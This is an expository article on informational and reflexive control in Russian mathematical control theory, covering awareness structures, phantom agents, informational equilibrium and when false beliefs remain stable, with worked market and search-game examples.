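# Informational and reflexive control in Russian mathematical control theory

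## What is informational control, and where does the theory come from?

Informational control means steering people's decisions by influencing what they believe, while their payoffs and the rules they act under stay the same. For example, suppose a middleman sells a manufacturer's goods, and only the middleman knows the market price. The two agree in advance how to split the income. The middleman then reports a price, which may be false, and the manufacturer decides how much to make. The reported price determines the output without any order or bonus to the manufacturer.

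Since the early 2000s, Dmitry Novikov, Alexander Chkhartishvili and colleagues at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow have built a mathematical theory of such steering. In this theory, the principal is the party that steers, and the agents are the decision-makers it tries to influence. Each agent picks the action that is best given its beliefs. The principal sets the conditions of the agents' game but does not play in it. The state of nature, written θ, is the uncertain fact on which payoffs depend, here the market price.

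*Прикладные модели информационного управления* ("Applied Models of Informational Control"; Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2004) defines informational control as influence on the agents' awareness structure, meaning everything the agents believe about θ, about each other's beliefs and so on, with the aim of changing the outcome of the game. Other writers use the phrase for the act of passing on a message, whereas Novikov and Chkhartishvili treat information as the thing the principal controls. They assume that the principal can create any awareness structure from some given set, and they work out what follows without addressing how to create it. Their theorems on this definition therefore don't show whether anyone will believe the principal's message. The school has not always kept to this usage. Chkhartishvili's lecture *Рефлексивные игры и информационное управление* ("Reflexive Games and Informational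 Control", 2013) defines informational control simply as control by communicating information.

### Games and common knowledge

A game is any situation in which each participant's payoff depends on what the others do. *Теория управления организационными системами в популярном изложении* (Novikov, 2026), a popular book on the control of organizations written partly for schoolchildren, gives the example of drivers choosing between two routes from town A to town B. Each route consists of a bypass that always takes 45 minutes and a short road that takes 40x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it.

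A best response is the action that serves an agent best given what the others do. If all the other drivers choose the northern route, it takes 85 minutes and the empty southern route takes 45, so the best response is to go south. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own action. In this example, half the drivers take each route at equilibrium. Every trip then takes 65 minutes, and a driver who switches routes saves no time.

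An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose the authorities build a two-minute bridge between the two short roads. Every driver now uses both short roads, and the trip takes 40 + 2 + 40 = 82 minutes. Nobody goes back to a bypass, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

Nash equilibrium also stops an endless chain of reasoning. A player who wants to predict a rational opponent must consider what the opponent expects the player to do, then that the opponent knows the player is considering this, and so on. The chain stops at a Nash equilibrium because each player already expects what the others do.

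This normally presupposes that the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An old puzzle that Novikov retells shows how this differs from ordinary knowledge. Alice and Bob sit in a railway compartment, each with a dirty face, and each sees only the other's. The conductor announces that someone in the compartment has a dirty face. Both already knew that, but until the announcement Alice did not know that Bob knew. She can now reason that if her own face were clean, Bob would see that, conclude that his was the dirty one, and blush. Bob does not blush, so Alice realizes that her own face is dirty and blushes.

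*Reflexive models of decision-making* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2004), a review article, starts from the observation that most equilibrium concepts require common knowledge, while in general agents hold different beliefs about one another's beliefs. In intermediate cases, two players may understand a game differently and both be fully aware of the difference, or a player may wrongly take something for common knowledge. To cover all of these cases, the school replaces Nash equilibrium with informational equilibrium, in which every agent responds best to what it expects the others to do, given its own beliefs about their beliefs. The two concepts coincide when the state of nature is common knowledge, as *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (2018) notes, so informational equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium.

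### Burkov's school and the levers of control

The theory developed within an older one, the theory of active systems. V. N. Burkov (1939–2025), also at the Institute of Control Sciences, introduced the concept of an active system in 1969. A control engineer can describe a machine by a differential equation and compute how it will respond, but people have their own goals, may misreport what they know, and adapt to the rules they face. Novikov illustrates this with a story about a medieval town that paid a coin for every dead rat. The townspeople started breeding rats, and released them when the magistrates stopped paying.

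Burkov and his colleagues therefore modeled control as a game. The principal sets plans, incentives or other conditions, the agents choose their actions, and the principal judges the conditions by the outcome. Burkov's fair play principle, from the same year, concerns plans under which agents have no reason to misreport. At about the same time, Yu. B. Germeier's group at the Computing Center of the USSR Academy of Sciences was working on hierarchical games. Like Germeier's group, Burkov's school usually judges a control by the worst outcome it could lead to. This work ran parallel to Western mechanism design, the economic theory of how to design rules for self-interested participants. According to Novikov's survey of both traditions, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), they did not cite each other in their early years.

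From the early 2000s, Novikov generalized Burkov's theory into a theory of control in organizations. Its main monograph was published in 2005, with a fourth edition in 2022. Novikov describes an organization by who takes part, how the participants are connected, what each may do, what each wants, what each knows, and in what order they act. A principal can try to change any of these. Novikov treats the order of moves as part of structure, so there are five types of control: control of staff, control of structure, institutional control (of permitted actions), motivational control (of preferences, usually through pay and penalties) and informational control (of what participants know).

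A small calculation shows the differences between controlling permitted actions, payoffs and beliefs. Suppose a firm can make x units at a cost of x²/2 and sell them for 10 each. Its profit, 10x − x²/2, is highest at x = 10, but an authority wants it to make only 6.

| Lever | What the authority does | Output | Firm expects to earn | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Caps output at 6 | 6 | 42 | 42 |
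| Motivational | Taxes each unit at 4 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Informational | Persuades the firm that the price will be 6 | 6 | 18 | 42 |

The output is the same each time, but under the false forecast the firm earns 42 instead of the 18 it expected, and so learns that the forecast was wrong. Unlike a cap or a tax, a false forecast depends on the firm's not knowing the truth, which is why so much of the theory deals with what agents observe after they act.

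Novikov calls institutional control the harshest of the three types, motivational control softer, and informational control the softest and least studied. "Soft" must refer to the lack of compulsion, since the effect on output may be just as large. The principal doesn't have to lie, because Novikov allows for withholding information as well as adding it. He cites the maxim of telling the truth and only the truth, but not the whole truth.

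The principal does not need formal authority either. In one of Novikov's stories, a notice on the door of a block of flats gave 16 June as the date hot water would return. On the 19th there was still none, and workmen told a resident that the maintenance was over but that they lacked a tool for the last step. The resident changed the date on the notice to 16 July. So many neighbours pressed the management company that day that the hot water was running by evening. They had not agreed to act together. Each acted in their own interest on the same signal without knowing who had sent it, and Novikov counts this anonymity as part of the technique.

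### What came from Lefebvre

The Soviet scholar Vladimir Lefebvre introduced the term "reflexive games" in 1965, before this theory was developed. Reflexion here means thinking about thinking, whether one's own or someone else's. Lefebvre studied conflicts in which each side models the other's reasoning and tries to supply premises for it. Novikov considers the Allied disinformation before the Normandy landings to be almost exactly what Lefebvre studied. He dates Lefebvre's first work on the logic of reflexive games to two years before John Harsanyi's Bayesian games, which became the standard Western model of players with private information.

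Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, nevertheless describe Lefebvre's publications as qualitative discussions. They object that he gave no general solution concept, meaning a rule that predicts players' actions from a description of the players and their beliefs. His models were algebraic but had no payoff functions, so players had nothing to maximize and there was no equilibrium to find. An analyst can use such a model to describe how a deceiver and a victim see each other, but needs payoffs and a solution concept to work out which of two deceptions would benefit the deceiver more. Novikov and Chkhartishvili are not neutral judges of a predecessor, but readers can easily check whether his models have payoffs and an equilibrium.

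They added the missing parts over several years. In *Активный прогноз* ("Active Forecast"), Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2002) studied public statements about the future that help to bring that future about, such as a rumour that salt is about to become expensive, which empties the shops of salt. They also covered informational regulation, which uses messages about the state of nature, and reflexive control, which uses messages about what other agents believe.

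Their monograph *Reflexive Games* followed in 2003. It already contained awareness structures, phantom agents (agents as other agents imagine them), and the principal's problem of choosing the beliefs that lead to the most favourable equilibrium. The 2004 book on applied models covered sixteen situations, including a submarine hiding from a helicopter, bribery among officials, insurance and an election campaign. It also distinguished stable equilibria, in which everyone's expectations come true, from unstable ones. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2005) devoted an article to this question, *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games*.

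Meanwhile, the school extended its methods to social networks (2010) and later to mobs (2016). Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014) presented the theory in English at book length in *Reflexion and Control Mathematical Models*. Novikov's 2026 survey is the latest overview, and much of this chronology relies on it. Novikov is writing about his own school, and he states that he made active use of large language models to collect and organize the material. The publication dates are more reliable than his judgements about who anticipated whom.

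### Two kinds of reflexion

The 2003 monograph also drew a distinction on which the rest of the theory depends. Informational reflexion is an agent's thinking about uncertain facts and about what other agents know or believe about those facts. Alice uses it in the railway compartment when she doesn't know the state of her own face and works it out by considering what Bob must know.

Strategic reflexion is thinking about how others decide, given what they know. Novikov's example is a penalty kick. The kicker usually shoots to the right, and the goalkeeper knows this, so the goalkeeper should dive right. But if the kicker realizes that the goalkeeper knows, the kicker should shoot left, and the goalkeeper should dive left. One more round of the same reasoning brings both back to the right. Both players know all the facts about the game, but neither knows at which step the other will stop reasoning.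 Because there are only two corners, the choices start to repeat at the second step, so Novikov puts the greatest useful depth of reflexion at two.

An agent may need both kinds of reflexion, first to judge what the others know and then to predict what they will do with it. The theory of informational control simplifies this by holding the strategic side fixed. Every agent chooses its best response to what it expects and assumes that the others do the same, so only beliefs vary. The school has a parallel theory of strategic reflexion, in which agents differ in rank. An agent of rank 1 assumes that no other agent is reflecting, an agent of rank 2 allows for agents of rank 1, and so on.

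### Three meanings of "reflexive control"

"Reflexive control" has different meanings in these neighbouring literatures. Lefebvre used it to mean giving an opponent the grounds for a decision that suits the sender, which covers many methods, including forged documents, decoys and feigned weakness.

In their 2014 survey, Novikov and Chkhartishvili apply the phrase to strategic reflexion, where the principal changes how many agents reason at each depth but need not change the agents' beliefs about θ.

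The third meaning, the narrow one from the 2002 book, is telling an agent what the other agents believe. This is the meaning that belongs to informational control. Even within the school, the term is used loosely. In the popular book, Novikov illustrates reflexive control with Masha, who wants to go to a concert while Petya wants to watch football. She tells him that, according to his friend Vasya, everyone will be gathering outside the concert hall that day, and Petya then proposes the concert himself. Masha has made the concert more attractive to Petya without telling him what anyone believes about an uncertain fact, so the example fits Lefebvre's broad sense better than the narrow one.

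A case that does fit the narrow sense is a firm that hears, truly or falsely, that its only competitor expects high demand. The firm concludes that the competitor will produce a lot and push the price down, so it cuts its output, although its own estimate of demand has not changed.

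## How are beliefs about beliefs written down, and what do agents do with them?

To predict what a firm will do after hearing what its competitor expects, Novikov and Chkhartishvili needed a notation for beliefs about beliefs at any depth and a rule for turning those beliefs into actions.

### The awareness structure

Each agent has a number from 1 to n. The symbol θ_i stands for agent i's belief about the state of nature, θ_ij for agent i's belief about agent j's belief, and θ_ijk for what agent i thinks agent j thinks agent k believes. If firm 1 expects demand of 8 and thinks firm 2 expects 12, then θ_1 = 8 and θ_12 = 12. Firm 2's actual estimate, θ_2, may differ from 12, because the theory allows agents to be wrong about one another.

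The strings of numbers have no maximum length. All the beliefs whose string starts with i make up agent i's awareness structure, I_i, and the structures of all the agents together make up the awareness structure of the game, I. This is an infinite tree with n branches at every node, and each agent knows only its own part of it. In this basic version, every belief is a single value that the agent holds with certainty, though the school also has a version for agents who are unsure.

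*Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* assumes that each agent knows its own beliefs, so θ_ii = θ_i, and that every agent assumes the same of everyone else. It calls this the axiom of self-awareness. A number that occurs twice in a row in a string therefore counts only once, so θ_1221 is the same as θ_121. With two agents, only alternating strings remain: θ_1, θ_12, θ_121 and so on for agent 1, and θ_2, θ_21, θ_212 and so on for agent 2.

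One can calculate with an infinite tree only if it repeats itself at some point, and most trees of interest do. For example, if everyone takes the same value of θ to be common knowledge, every level of the tree is a copy of the top one. In their 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili define the complexity of an awareness structure as the number of different subtrees in it. Its depth is the number of levels that remain after cutting away, from the bottom up, every subtree that already occurs higher up. Common knowledge among n agents has complexity n and depth one.

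### Phantom agents

To predict firm 2's output, firm 1 has to imagine firm 2 deciding on the basis of θ_12, θ_121 and the rest of that branch. This imagined firm is a phantom agent, labelled 12. It exists only in firm 1's mind, but firm 1 responds to it because firm 1 has no access to the real firm 2's thinking. Phantom 12 in turn responds to phantom 121, which is firm 1's idea of how firm 2 sees firm 1.

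The following example shows the effect a phantom can have. Suppose that two firms sell their output at a price of θ − x_1 − x_2, where x_i is firm i's output, and that firm i has costs of x_i²/2. Firm 1's profit is then (θ − x_1 − x_2)x_1 − x_1²/2. Profit is highest when its derivative with respect to x_1, θ − x_2 − 3x_1, equals zero, so a firm's best response is one third of the difference between θ and the output it expects from its competitor. If it is common knowledge that θ is 8, each firm produces 2 units.

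Now suppose that firm 1 still believes that θ is 8, but thinks firm 2 believes it is common knowledge that θ is 12. Phantoms 12 and 121 then make 3 units each. Firm 1 expects 3 units from its competitor and makes (8 − 3)/3, or about 1.67. Its estimate of demand has not changed, and the real firm 2 need not have done anything.

### The graph of a game

Because the tree repeats itself, one can draw it as a finite graph with one point for each distinct agent, real or phantom. Arrows run to each agent from the agents it considers when it decides. If two agents consider each other, the arrow between them has two heads, so common knowledge between agents 1 and 2 is written 1 ↔ 2.

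Chkhartishvili's 2013 lecture illustrates this with Chen Kaige's film *The Emperor and the Assassin*. An assassin comes to the emperor's court posing as the ambassador of a neighbouring state. The emperor knows who his visitor is and thinks the assassin suspects nothing, but the assassin knows that the emperor knows.

| Label | Who this is | Who the visitor is, in this agent's view |
|---|---|---|
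| 1 | The emperor | An assassin |
| 2 | The assassin | An assassin |
| 12 | The assassin as the emperor imagines him, confident that his disguise is working | An assassin |
| 121 | The unsuspecting emperor whom that imagined assassin expects to meet | An ambassador |
| 1212 | The genuine ambassador whom the unsuspecting emperor expects to receive | An ambassador |

The graph is 2 ← 1 ← 12 ← 121 ↔ 1212. Two of these agents are real and three are phantoms, so the complexity is five. The chain ends in a double arrow because the unsuspecting emperor and the genuine ambassador understand each other perfectly.

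If a path of arrows leads from one agent to another, the second has a correct picture of the first. Here a path leads from every other agent to the assassin, so he understands the whole situation. No path leads from the assassin to the emperor. The emperor is right about the visitor's identity but still prepares for the wrong man, 12. Working out who gains from this would also require each man's possible actions and payoffs, which the graph doesn't include.

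### Informational equilibrium

An informational equilibrium assigns an action to every agent in the graph, including the phantoms. It has to meet three conditions, which Novikov and Chkhartishvili also put into words in their 2014 survey:

1. The awareness structure has finite complexity, so the game involves a finite number of real and phantom agents.
2. Agents with the same awareness structure and the same role choose the same action.
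3. Every agent chooses a best response to the actions it expects from the others, given its own belief about θ.

In symbols, the third condition is

x_σi ∈ Argmax f_i(θ_σi, x_σi1, …, x_σi,i−1, x_i, x_σi,i+1, …, x_σin),

where the maximum is over all the actions x_i open to agent i. Here f_i is agent i's payoff, and σ is any string of agents' numbers. If σ is empty, the formula describes the real agent i, and otherwise it describes agent i as somebody imagines it. For the real firm 1 in the example above, the formula contains θ_1 and x_12 but neither the true θ nor the real x_2. An agent can therefore respond perfectly to its expectations and still choose badly.

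Identical agents act identically, so a structure of complexity ν leads to at most ν different equations, however long the strings of beliefs are. The emperor's story would lead to five equations.

Such a set of equations may have no solution, but Chkhartishvili's lecture gives conditions that guarantee one. The awareness structure must have finite complexity, and each agent's set of actions must be convex and compact, which for a single number means an interval that includes its endpoints. Each payoff must be continuous in all the actions and strictly concave in the agent's own action. Strict concavity means that the payoff curve bends downward everywhere, so each agent has exactly one best response, which changes without jumps as the agent's expectations change. Treating each real or phantom agent as a separate player then gives an ordinary game, and a standard fixed-point argument shows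 that this game has an equilibrium, possibly more than one.

Novikov's lecture *Теория рефлексивных игр* ("Theory of Reflexive Games") gives another way to show that an informational equilibrium exists, for finite structures that end in common knowledge among the phantoms at the lowest level. The equilibrium exists if any group of the agents would have a Nash equilibrium when their beliefs were common knowledge and everyone outside the group had already fixed an action. One can find it by solving the game of the lowest phantoms and working upward, as in the calculation for the two firms.

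### Two optimists and a pessimist

Both lectures use a market with three firms to show how beliefs about beliefs change an outcome. Firm i's payoff is f_i = (θ − x_1 − x_2 − x_3)x_i − x_i²/2, where θ is either 1 or 2. Firms 1 and 2 are optimists who believe that θ = 2, and firm 3 is a pessimist who believes that θ = 1. As before, a firm's best response is to produce a third of the difference between θ and the total output it expects from the others, or nothing if that difference is negative.

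Suppose first that these differing views are common knowledge. Each firm knows what the others believe and thinks they are mistaken if they disagree with it. There are three equations:

- x_1 = (2 − x_2 − x_3)/3
- x_2 = (2 − x_1 − x_3)/3
- x_3 = (1 − x_1 − x_2)/3

The optimists are in the same position, so x_1 = x_2, and the first equation becomes 4x_1 + x_3 = 2. The last equation becomes 3x_3 = 1 − 2x_1. Together they give x_1 = x_2 = 1/2 and x_3 = 0.

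Suppose instead that the pessimist thinks everyone is a pessimist and takes this to be common knowledge, while the optimists know that it thinks so. There are now two phantoms, 31 and 32, which are the optimists as the pessimist imagines them. The pessimist believes all three firms are alike, so it expects each to make the same amount c, where c = (1 − 2c)/3, which gives c = 1/5. The optimists correctly predict that the pessimist will make 1/5, so each of them solves x_1 = (2 − x_1 − 1/5)/3 and makes 9/20. The real actions are therefore 9/20, 9/20 and 1/5.

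The pessimist believes that θ = 1 in both cases. When it knows that its rivals are optimists, it expects them to make one unit between them, which it thinks will push the price down to zero, so it stays out of the market. When it mistakenly thinks its rivals are also pessimists, it expects them to make only 2/5 of a unit between them, so it makes 1/5 of a unit itself. The optimists anticipate this and make slightly less than in the first case.

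Whether this mistake hurts the pessimist depends on the true θ. If θ is 2, the total output of 11/10 leaves a price of 9/10, and the pessimist earns 0.16. It would have earned nothing if it had understood its rivals. If θ is 1, the price falls to −1/10 and the pessimist loses 0.04. The price differs from the expected 2/5 in both cases, so a pessimist who sees it will notice that something is wrong.

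In another variant from Novikov's lecture, all three firms believe that θ = 2, but firms 1 and 3 each mistake the other for a pessimist who thinks that everyone is a pessimist. Firm 2 knows what both of them believe. The imagined pessimist would produce 1/5, as before. Firm 1 therefore solves x_1 = (2 − x_2 − 1/5)/3, firm 3 does the same, and firm 2 solves x_2 = (2 − x_1 − x_3)/3. The firms produce 17/35, 12/35 and 17/35, whereas each would produce 14/35 if their optimism were common knowledge. Firms 1 and 3 produce more because each expects the other to produce little, and firm 2 produces less in response. If θ really is 2, firm 2 earns the least, about 0.18, even though it is the only firm with no false beliefs. The others earn about 0.22, and all three would have earned 0.24 under common knowledge.

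These equations are easy to solve because the best responses are linear. For this class of games, *The Incentive-Targeting Problem in a Reflexive Game with a Point-Type Awareness Structure* shows that an informational equilibrium is analogous to a Nash equilibrium on a network, in which each player responds only to its neighbours. The paper gives explicit formulas for the equilibrium actions, as well as conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium.

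### How many levels of belief matter?

A principal who wants to steer agents through their beliefs needs to know how many levels of the belief tree to consider. According to the 2004 book, people rarely reason beyond the second or third level in practice, but there are no rigorous results on this. The school's theorems instead address whether deeper reasoning would lead to any new actions, even for an agent willing to reason indefinitely.

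In the example with two firms, a mistaken belief has less effect at each deeper level. When firm 1 thought that firm 2 took a value of 12 to be common knowledge, firm 1's output fell from 2 to 1.67. Suppose instead that both firms believe the value is 8, and firm 1 knows this, but firm 1 thinks that firm 2 wrongly believes firm 1 takes 12 to be common knowledge. The firm 2 that firm 1 imagines, phantom 12, then produces 1.67, so firm 1 produces 2.11. Firm 1's output rises instead of falling, and the change is a third as large. Moving the mistake one level deeper would reverse the effect again and divide it by three.

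Next, suppose everyone knows that θ lies between 8 and 12. Firm 1 has its own estimate, θ_1, and an estimate of firm 2's estimate, θ_12, and takes both to be common knowledge. Solving the two best-response equations gives x_1 = (3θ_1 − θ_12)/8. Firm 1's lowest possible output is 1.5, when θ_1 is 8 and θ_12 is 12, and its highest is 3.5, when θ_1 is 12 and θ_12 is 8. With a third level of belief, firm 1 may expect firm 2 to produce anything from 1.5 to 3.5. Firm 1's best responses to those outputs run from (8 − 3.5)/3 to (12 − 1.5)/3, which is again 1.5 to 3.5, so deeper reasoning does not widen the range.

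The school's name for a rule of this kind is a reflexive mapping. It takes the set of actions that an agent might expect from the others and returns all the best responses to them, for every possible value of θ. The mapping is stationary if applying it again and again never enlarges the set of the agent's actions. In two-person games with stationary mappings, Novikov's 2026 survey puts the highest useful rank of reflexion at two. An agent with a belief about θ and a belief about the other's belief can already arrive at every action that deeper reasoning would lead to. (The school is not consistent about how it counts. Novikov's lecture gives the same result as depth two but rank one, and states it for any number of agents.)

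The range from 1.5 to 3.5 assumes that the principal can choose firm 1's own estimate of θ. In the narrow sense of reflexive control, the principal changes only what an agent thinks others believe. If firm 1's estimate is fixed at 8, two levels of belief allow only outputs from 1.5 to 2, while a third level extends the range to about 2.17. So rank two, which is enough when the principal can influence the agent's beliefs at every level, may not be enough when the principal can't change the agent's own estimate.

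### The submarine and the helicopter

The 2004 book works out the useful rank of reflexion for each side in a search game, and the two ranks differ. A submarine hides along the edge of a rectangular corridor. A helicopter starts at one end and flies down the middle at a constant speed of its choice. Its detection range is θ − kα, where α is the speed and k is a positive constant, so flying faster shortens the range. The helicopter wants to find the submarine quickly, and the submarine wants to delay or avoid discovery.

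For example, suppose that the corridor is 6 km wide and that the helicopter can detect a submarine 5 km away when hovering, but loses 0.1 km of range for each km/h of speed. To cover the 3 km to the edge, it can fly at no more than 20 km/h. If all of this is common knowledge, the helicopter flies at 20 km/h and the submarine waits at the far end to postpone the inevitable. (The book assumes that this speed is within the helicopter's power and that finding the submarine is worth the extra time.)

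Now suppose the submarine's captain thinks that the pilot overestimates the hovering range as 6 km. The captain then expects the pilot to fly at 30 km/h, at which the true range is only 2 km, and to pass without noticing the submarine. The captain's best choice is the near end, where the submarine can break through at once. The decision therefore depends only on θ_2 and θ_21. The captain chooses the far end if θ_2 is at least as large as θ_21, and the near end otherwise. Positions in between are never best.

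The pilot has to predict this decision by comparing θ_12 with θ_121. To set the speed, the pilot also needs an estimate of the true range, θ_1. If the pilot expects the submarine at the far end, the best speed is the highest one that still covers the corridor. If the pilot expects it at the near end, any speed up to that limit works, because the helicopter would find the submarine immediately.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili then show by induction that further levels bring no new actions, because the pilot always faces an imagined submarine at one end or the other, and the captain always ends up with the same comparison. One step requires the extra assumption that when the captain can't tell which of many equally good speeds the pilot will choose, the captain prepares for the worst of them. The highest useful rank is therefore three for the helicopter and two for the submarine.

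### When deeper beliefs do matter

These limits depend on the game. In a two-agent game from Novikov's lecture, the mappings are not stationary. Agent 1's best response is θ(1 − x_2) and agent 2's is θx_1, with θ between 1/2 and 1 and all actions between 0 and 1. Agent 1 does less when it expects more from agent 2, and agent 2 does more when it expects more from agent 1. With two levels of belief, agent 1's possible actions run from 1/3 to 2/3. A third level widens the range to between 1/4 and 4/5, and a fourth to between 1/6 and 5/6. With enough levels, any action strictly between 0 and 1 is possible.

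The lecture also shows that deep beliefs can make behaviour chaotic. In this example agent 2 copies what it expects from agent 1, while agent 1's best response is 4θx_2(1 − x_2). Every two levels of the tree then amount to one step of the logistic map, a formula known for producing chaos. If it is common knowledge that θ is 1, agent 1 chooses 0.75. If θ is 1 at every level except the very bottom, where the phantoms share a belief in 0.99, agent 1 chooses about 0.09 after sixteen levels of reasoning. A principal could hardly steer such an agent, since a one percent error in a belief that nobody would state can change its action this much.

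Novikov's survey cites a result that, under a certain condition, structures of infinite depth make any admissible action an equilibrium. In a finite structure the reasoning must end, usually with phantoms who share a view of the game, and this restricts what the agents above them can expect. In an infinite structure, an agent can justify almost any action by expecting a suitable action from a phantom, who expects a suitable action from another phantom, and so on forever.

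Even then, each action in the chain must be a best response to the next one. In the two-firm market, an output of 4 fails this test. Firm 1 would make 4 units only if it believed θ was 12 and expected its competitor to make nothing. The competitor would make nothing only if it expected at least 8 units from firm 1, and no belief about θ could lead firm 1 to make that many.

The definition of informational equilibrium does not cover structures of infinite complexity. Chkhartishvili (2003), in *Bayes–Nash Equilibrium*, treated infinitely deep structures separately, using the tools of Bayesian games. Western game theorists have also found cases in which depth is decisive, such as the "email game", where knowledge of any finite depth leads to a different outcome from common knowledge. Novikov's survey attributes the contrast with the rank-two result to different assumptions, and lists the exact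 boundary between the two kinds of game as an open problem.

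## When does a false belief survive what the agent observes?

A Nash equilibrium sustains itself when the agents repeat the game, but an informational equilibrium may last only one round, as Novikov and Chkhartishvili point out in their survey. An agent that has misjudged the state of nature or another agent's beliefs may see a result it did not expect and act differently the next time. For example, a firm that expects a price of 6 and then sells at 10 will no longer believe that forecast.

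### Expected and actual observations

Whether a false belief survives depends on what the agent observes, so Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2004 book gives each agent i an observation function, w_i, which maps the state of nature and everyone's actions to what agent i observes. An agent might observe everything, only its own payoff, only the total of the others' actions, or nothing. The observation functions are common knowledge, so each agent knows what kind of thing the others will observe.

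An informational equilibrium is stable if every agent, real or phantom, observes exactly what it expected, which is also the definition in Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2005 article. For a real agent i, this means that

w_i(θ_i, x_i1, …, x_i, …, x_in) = w_i(θ, x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n).

The left side is what agent i expects to see, given its belief about θ and the actions it predicts. The right side is what it actually sees, given the true θ and the real actions. For a phantom agent ij, the left side contains θ_ij and the actions that ij expects. The right side contains θ_i and the actions that agent i expects, because the phantom is part of the world as agent i imagines it. The conditions for deeper phantoms follow the same pattern. An awareness structure of complexity ν leads to at most ν different such conditions. If no agent observes anything, all the conditions hold automatically and every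 informational equilibrium is stable.

An example from the book shows why checking one agent's expectations isn't enough. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and each sees only its own payoff. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

| State and agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, agent 1 plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| θ = 1, agent 1 plays 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| θ = 2, agent 1 plays 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
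| θ = 2, agent 1 plays 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The true state θ is 1. Agent 1 knows this, and also knows that agent 2 mistakenly believes it is common knowledge that θ is 2. In state 2, action 2 is better for each agent whatever the other does, so agent 2 plays action 2 and expects a payoff of 2. Agent 1 predicts this, plays action 2 as its best response in state 1, and gets the payoff of 2 it expected.

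Agent 2, however, gets 0. It could never get 0 in state 2, so it realizes that θ is 1. Next time it will play 1, which is better for it in state 1 whatever agent 1 does. Although agent 1 saw exactly what it expected, it then does best to switch to 1 too, and its payoff falls from 2 to 1.

A surprised phantom agent can have the same effect as a surprised real one. Suppose the true state θ is 2 and all the beliefs are as before. Both agents again play 2, and each earns the 2 it expected. But agent 1 still believes that θ is 1, so it thinks that agent 2 has just received 0 and will switch to action 1. Agent 1 therefore switches to action 1, although neither real agent has seen anything unexpected. Agent 2 keeps playing 2, so agent 1 now earns 1 per round instead of 2. Agent 1 cannot notice the mistake, because it would also earn 1 if θ were 1 and both agents played 1.

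### Wrong beliefs with the right outcome

Sometimes a false belief survives because the agent's errors cancel out. In another of the book's examples, three agents have the payoffs

f_i = x_i − x_i(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/r_i.

Here r_i is agent i's type, a characteristic of the agent. The higher an agent's type, the less it suffers when total activity grows. Each agent knows its own type and sees only the sum of the other two agents' actions. Its best response is half the difference between its type and the sum it expects from the other two.

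Agents 2 and 3 both have type r. Each wrongly believes that the other two agents have type c and that all three types are common knowledge. Agent 2 therefore expects each of the others to choose (2c − r)/4, and it chooses (3r − 2c)/4 itself. Agent 3 reasons the same way. Agent 1, whose type is r_1, knows what they believe, so it predicts both actions and responds with (2r_1 − 3r + 2c)/4.

Agent 2 therefore expects the actions of agents 1 and 3 to sum to (2c − r)/2. The sum it observes is r_1/2. The two are equal exactly when 2c = r_1 + r, so the equilibrium is stable if agent 2 is right about the sum of the others' types, even if it is wrong about each of them.

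For example, let r_1 = 6, r = 4 and c = 5. Agents 2 and 3 each expect the other two agents to choose 1.5 and 1.5, but the actual choices are 2.5 and 0.5. They see only the total, which is 3 either way, so they have no reason to doubt their beliefs. If c were 4, they would expect a total of 2 and see 3, and the equilibrium would be unstable. With c = 5, the equilibrium would also become unstable if agent 2 could see the two actions separately.

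If the true types became common knowledge, the agents would still choose 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. In general, agent 1 would choose (3r_1 − 2r)/4 and the others (2r − r_1)/4. The book calls a stable equilibrium true if the real agents' actions would still be an equilibrium under common knowledge of the true state or the true types, so agents can hold false beliefs in a true equilibrium.

The book also proves that every stable equilibrium is true if each agent's payoff depends only on its own type, its own action and what it observes of the others' actions. Each agent chooses the best response to what it expects to observe. In a stable equilibrium it does observe this, and nothing else about the other agents affects its payoff, so its action is also the best response to what they actually did. The example meets this condition because an agent's payoff depends on the others' actions only through their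 sum, which the agent observes.

### Wrong beliefs with a different outcome

A stable equilibrium is false if it would stop being an equilibrium once the truth became common knowledge. The book and Chkhartishvili's lecture illustrate this with a game in which two agents believe it is common knowledge that θ is 1, while θ is 2.

| State and agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
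| θ = 1 (believed), agent 1 plays 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| θ = 1 (believed), agent 1 plays 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| θ = 2 (real), agent 1 plays 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| θ = 2 (real), agent 1 plays 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two agents believe they are playing a game in which action 1 is better for each, whatever the other does. Both play action 1 and earn 2, as they expected. In the real game, action 2 is better for each whatever the other does, so if the truth were common knowledge, both would play action 2 and earn only 1.

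Both games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents are worse off when both choose selfishly than when both cooperate. Action 1 is the selfish choice in the believed game but the cooperative one in the real game, so these agents cooperate by mistake and gain from it.

In the book's version, the agents observe each other's actions. They would notice nothing if they saw their own payoffs as well, because two agents who both play 1 earn 2 each in either state. The false belief survives because neither agent ever tries action 2. An agent that did so would expect to earn 1 and would earn 3, which could not happen in state 1 while the other agent plays 1. (Western game theory has a closely related concept, self-confirming equilibrium.)

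### Learning from other agents' actions

Next, suppose that all agents see everyone's actions. In a stable equilibrium, every real and phantom agent must then have predicted every action correctly. The book also assumes that two different beliefs about θ never lead an agent to the same action in the same circumstances, so an agent's belief can be inferred from its action. Under this assumption, an equilibrium is stable exactly when all agents are right about what the others believe, at every level of the awareness structure. They may still disagree about θ, as long as the disagreement is common knowledge.

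The game above is a counterexample to the book's conclusion that false equilibria are impossible in this case. Its agents see each other's actions, and the two beliefs always lead to different actions, so the assumption holds. Each agent is right about what the other believes, but both are wrong about θ. Seeing what others do can correct an agent's beliefs about their beliefs, but it can't correct an error about the world that everyone shares.

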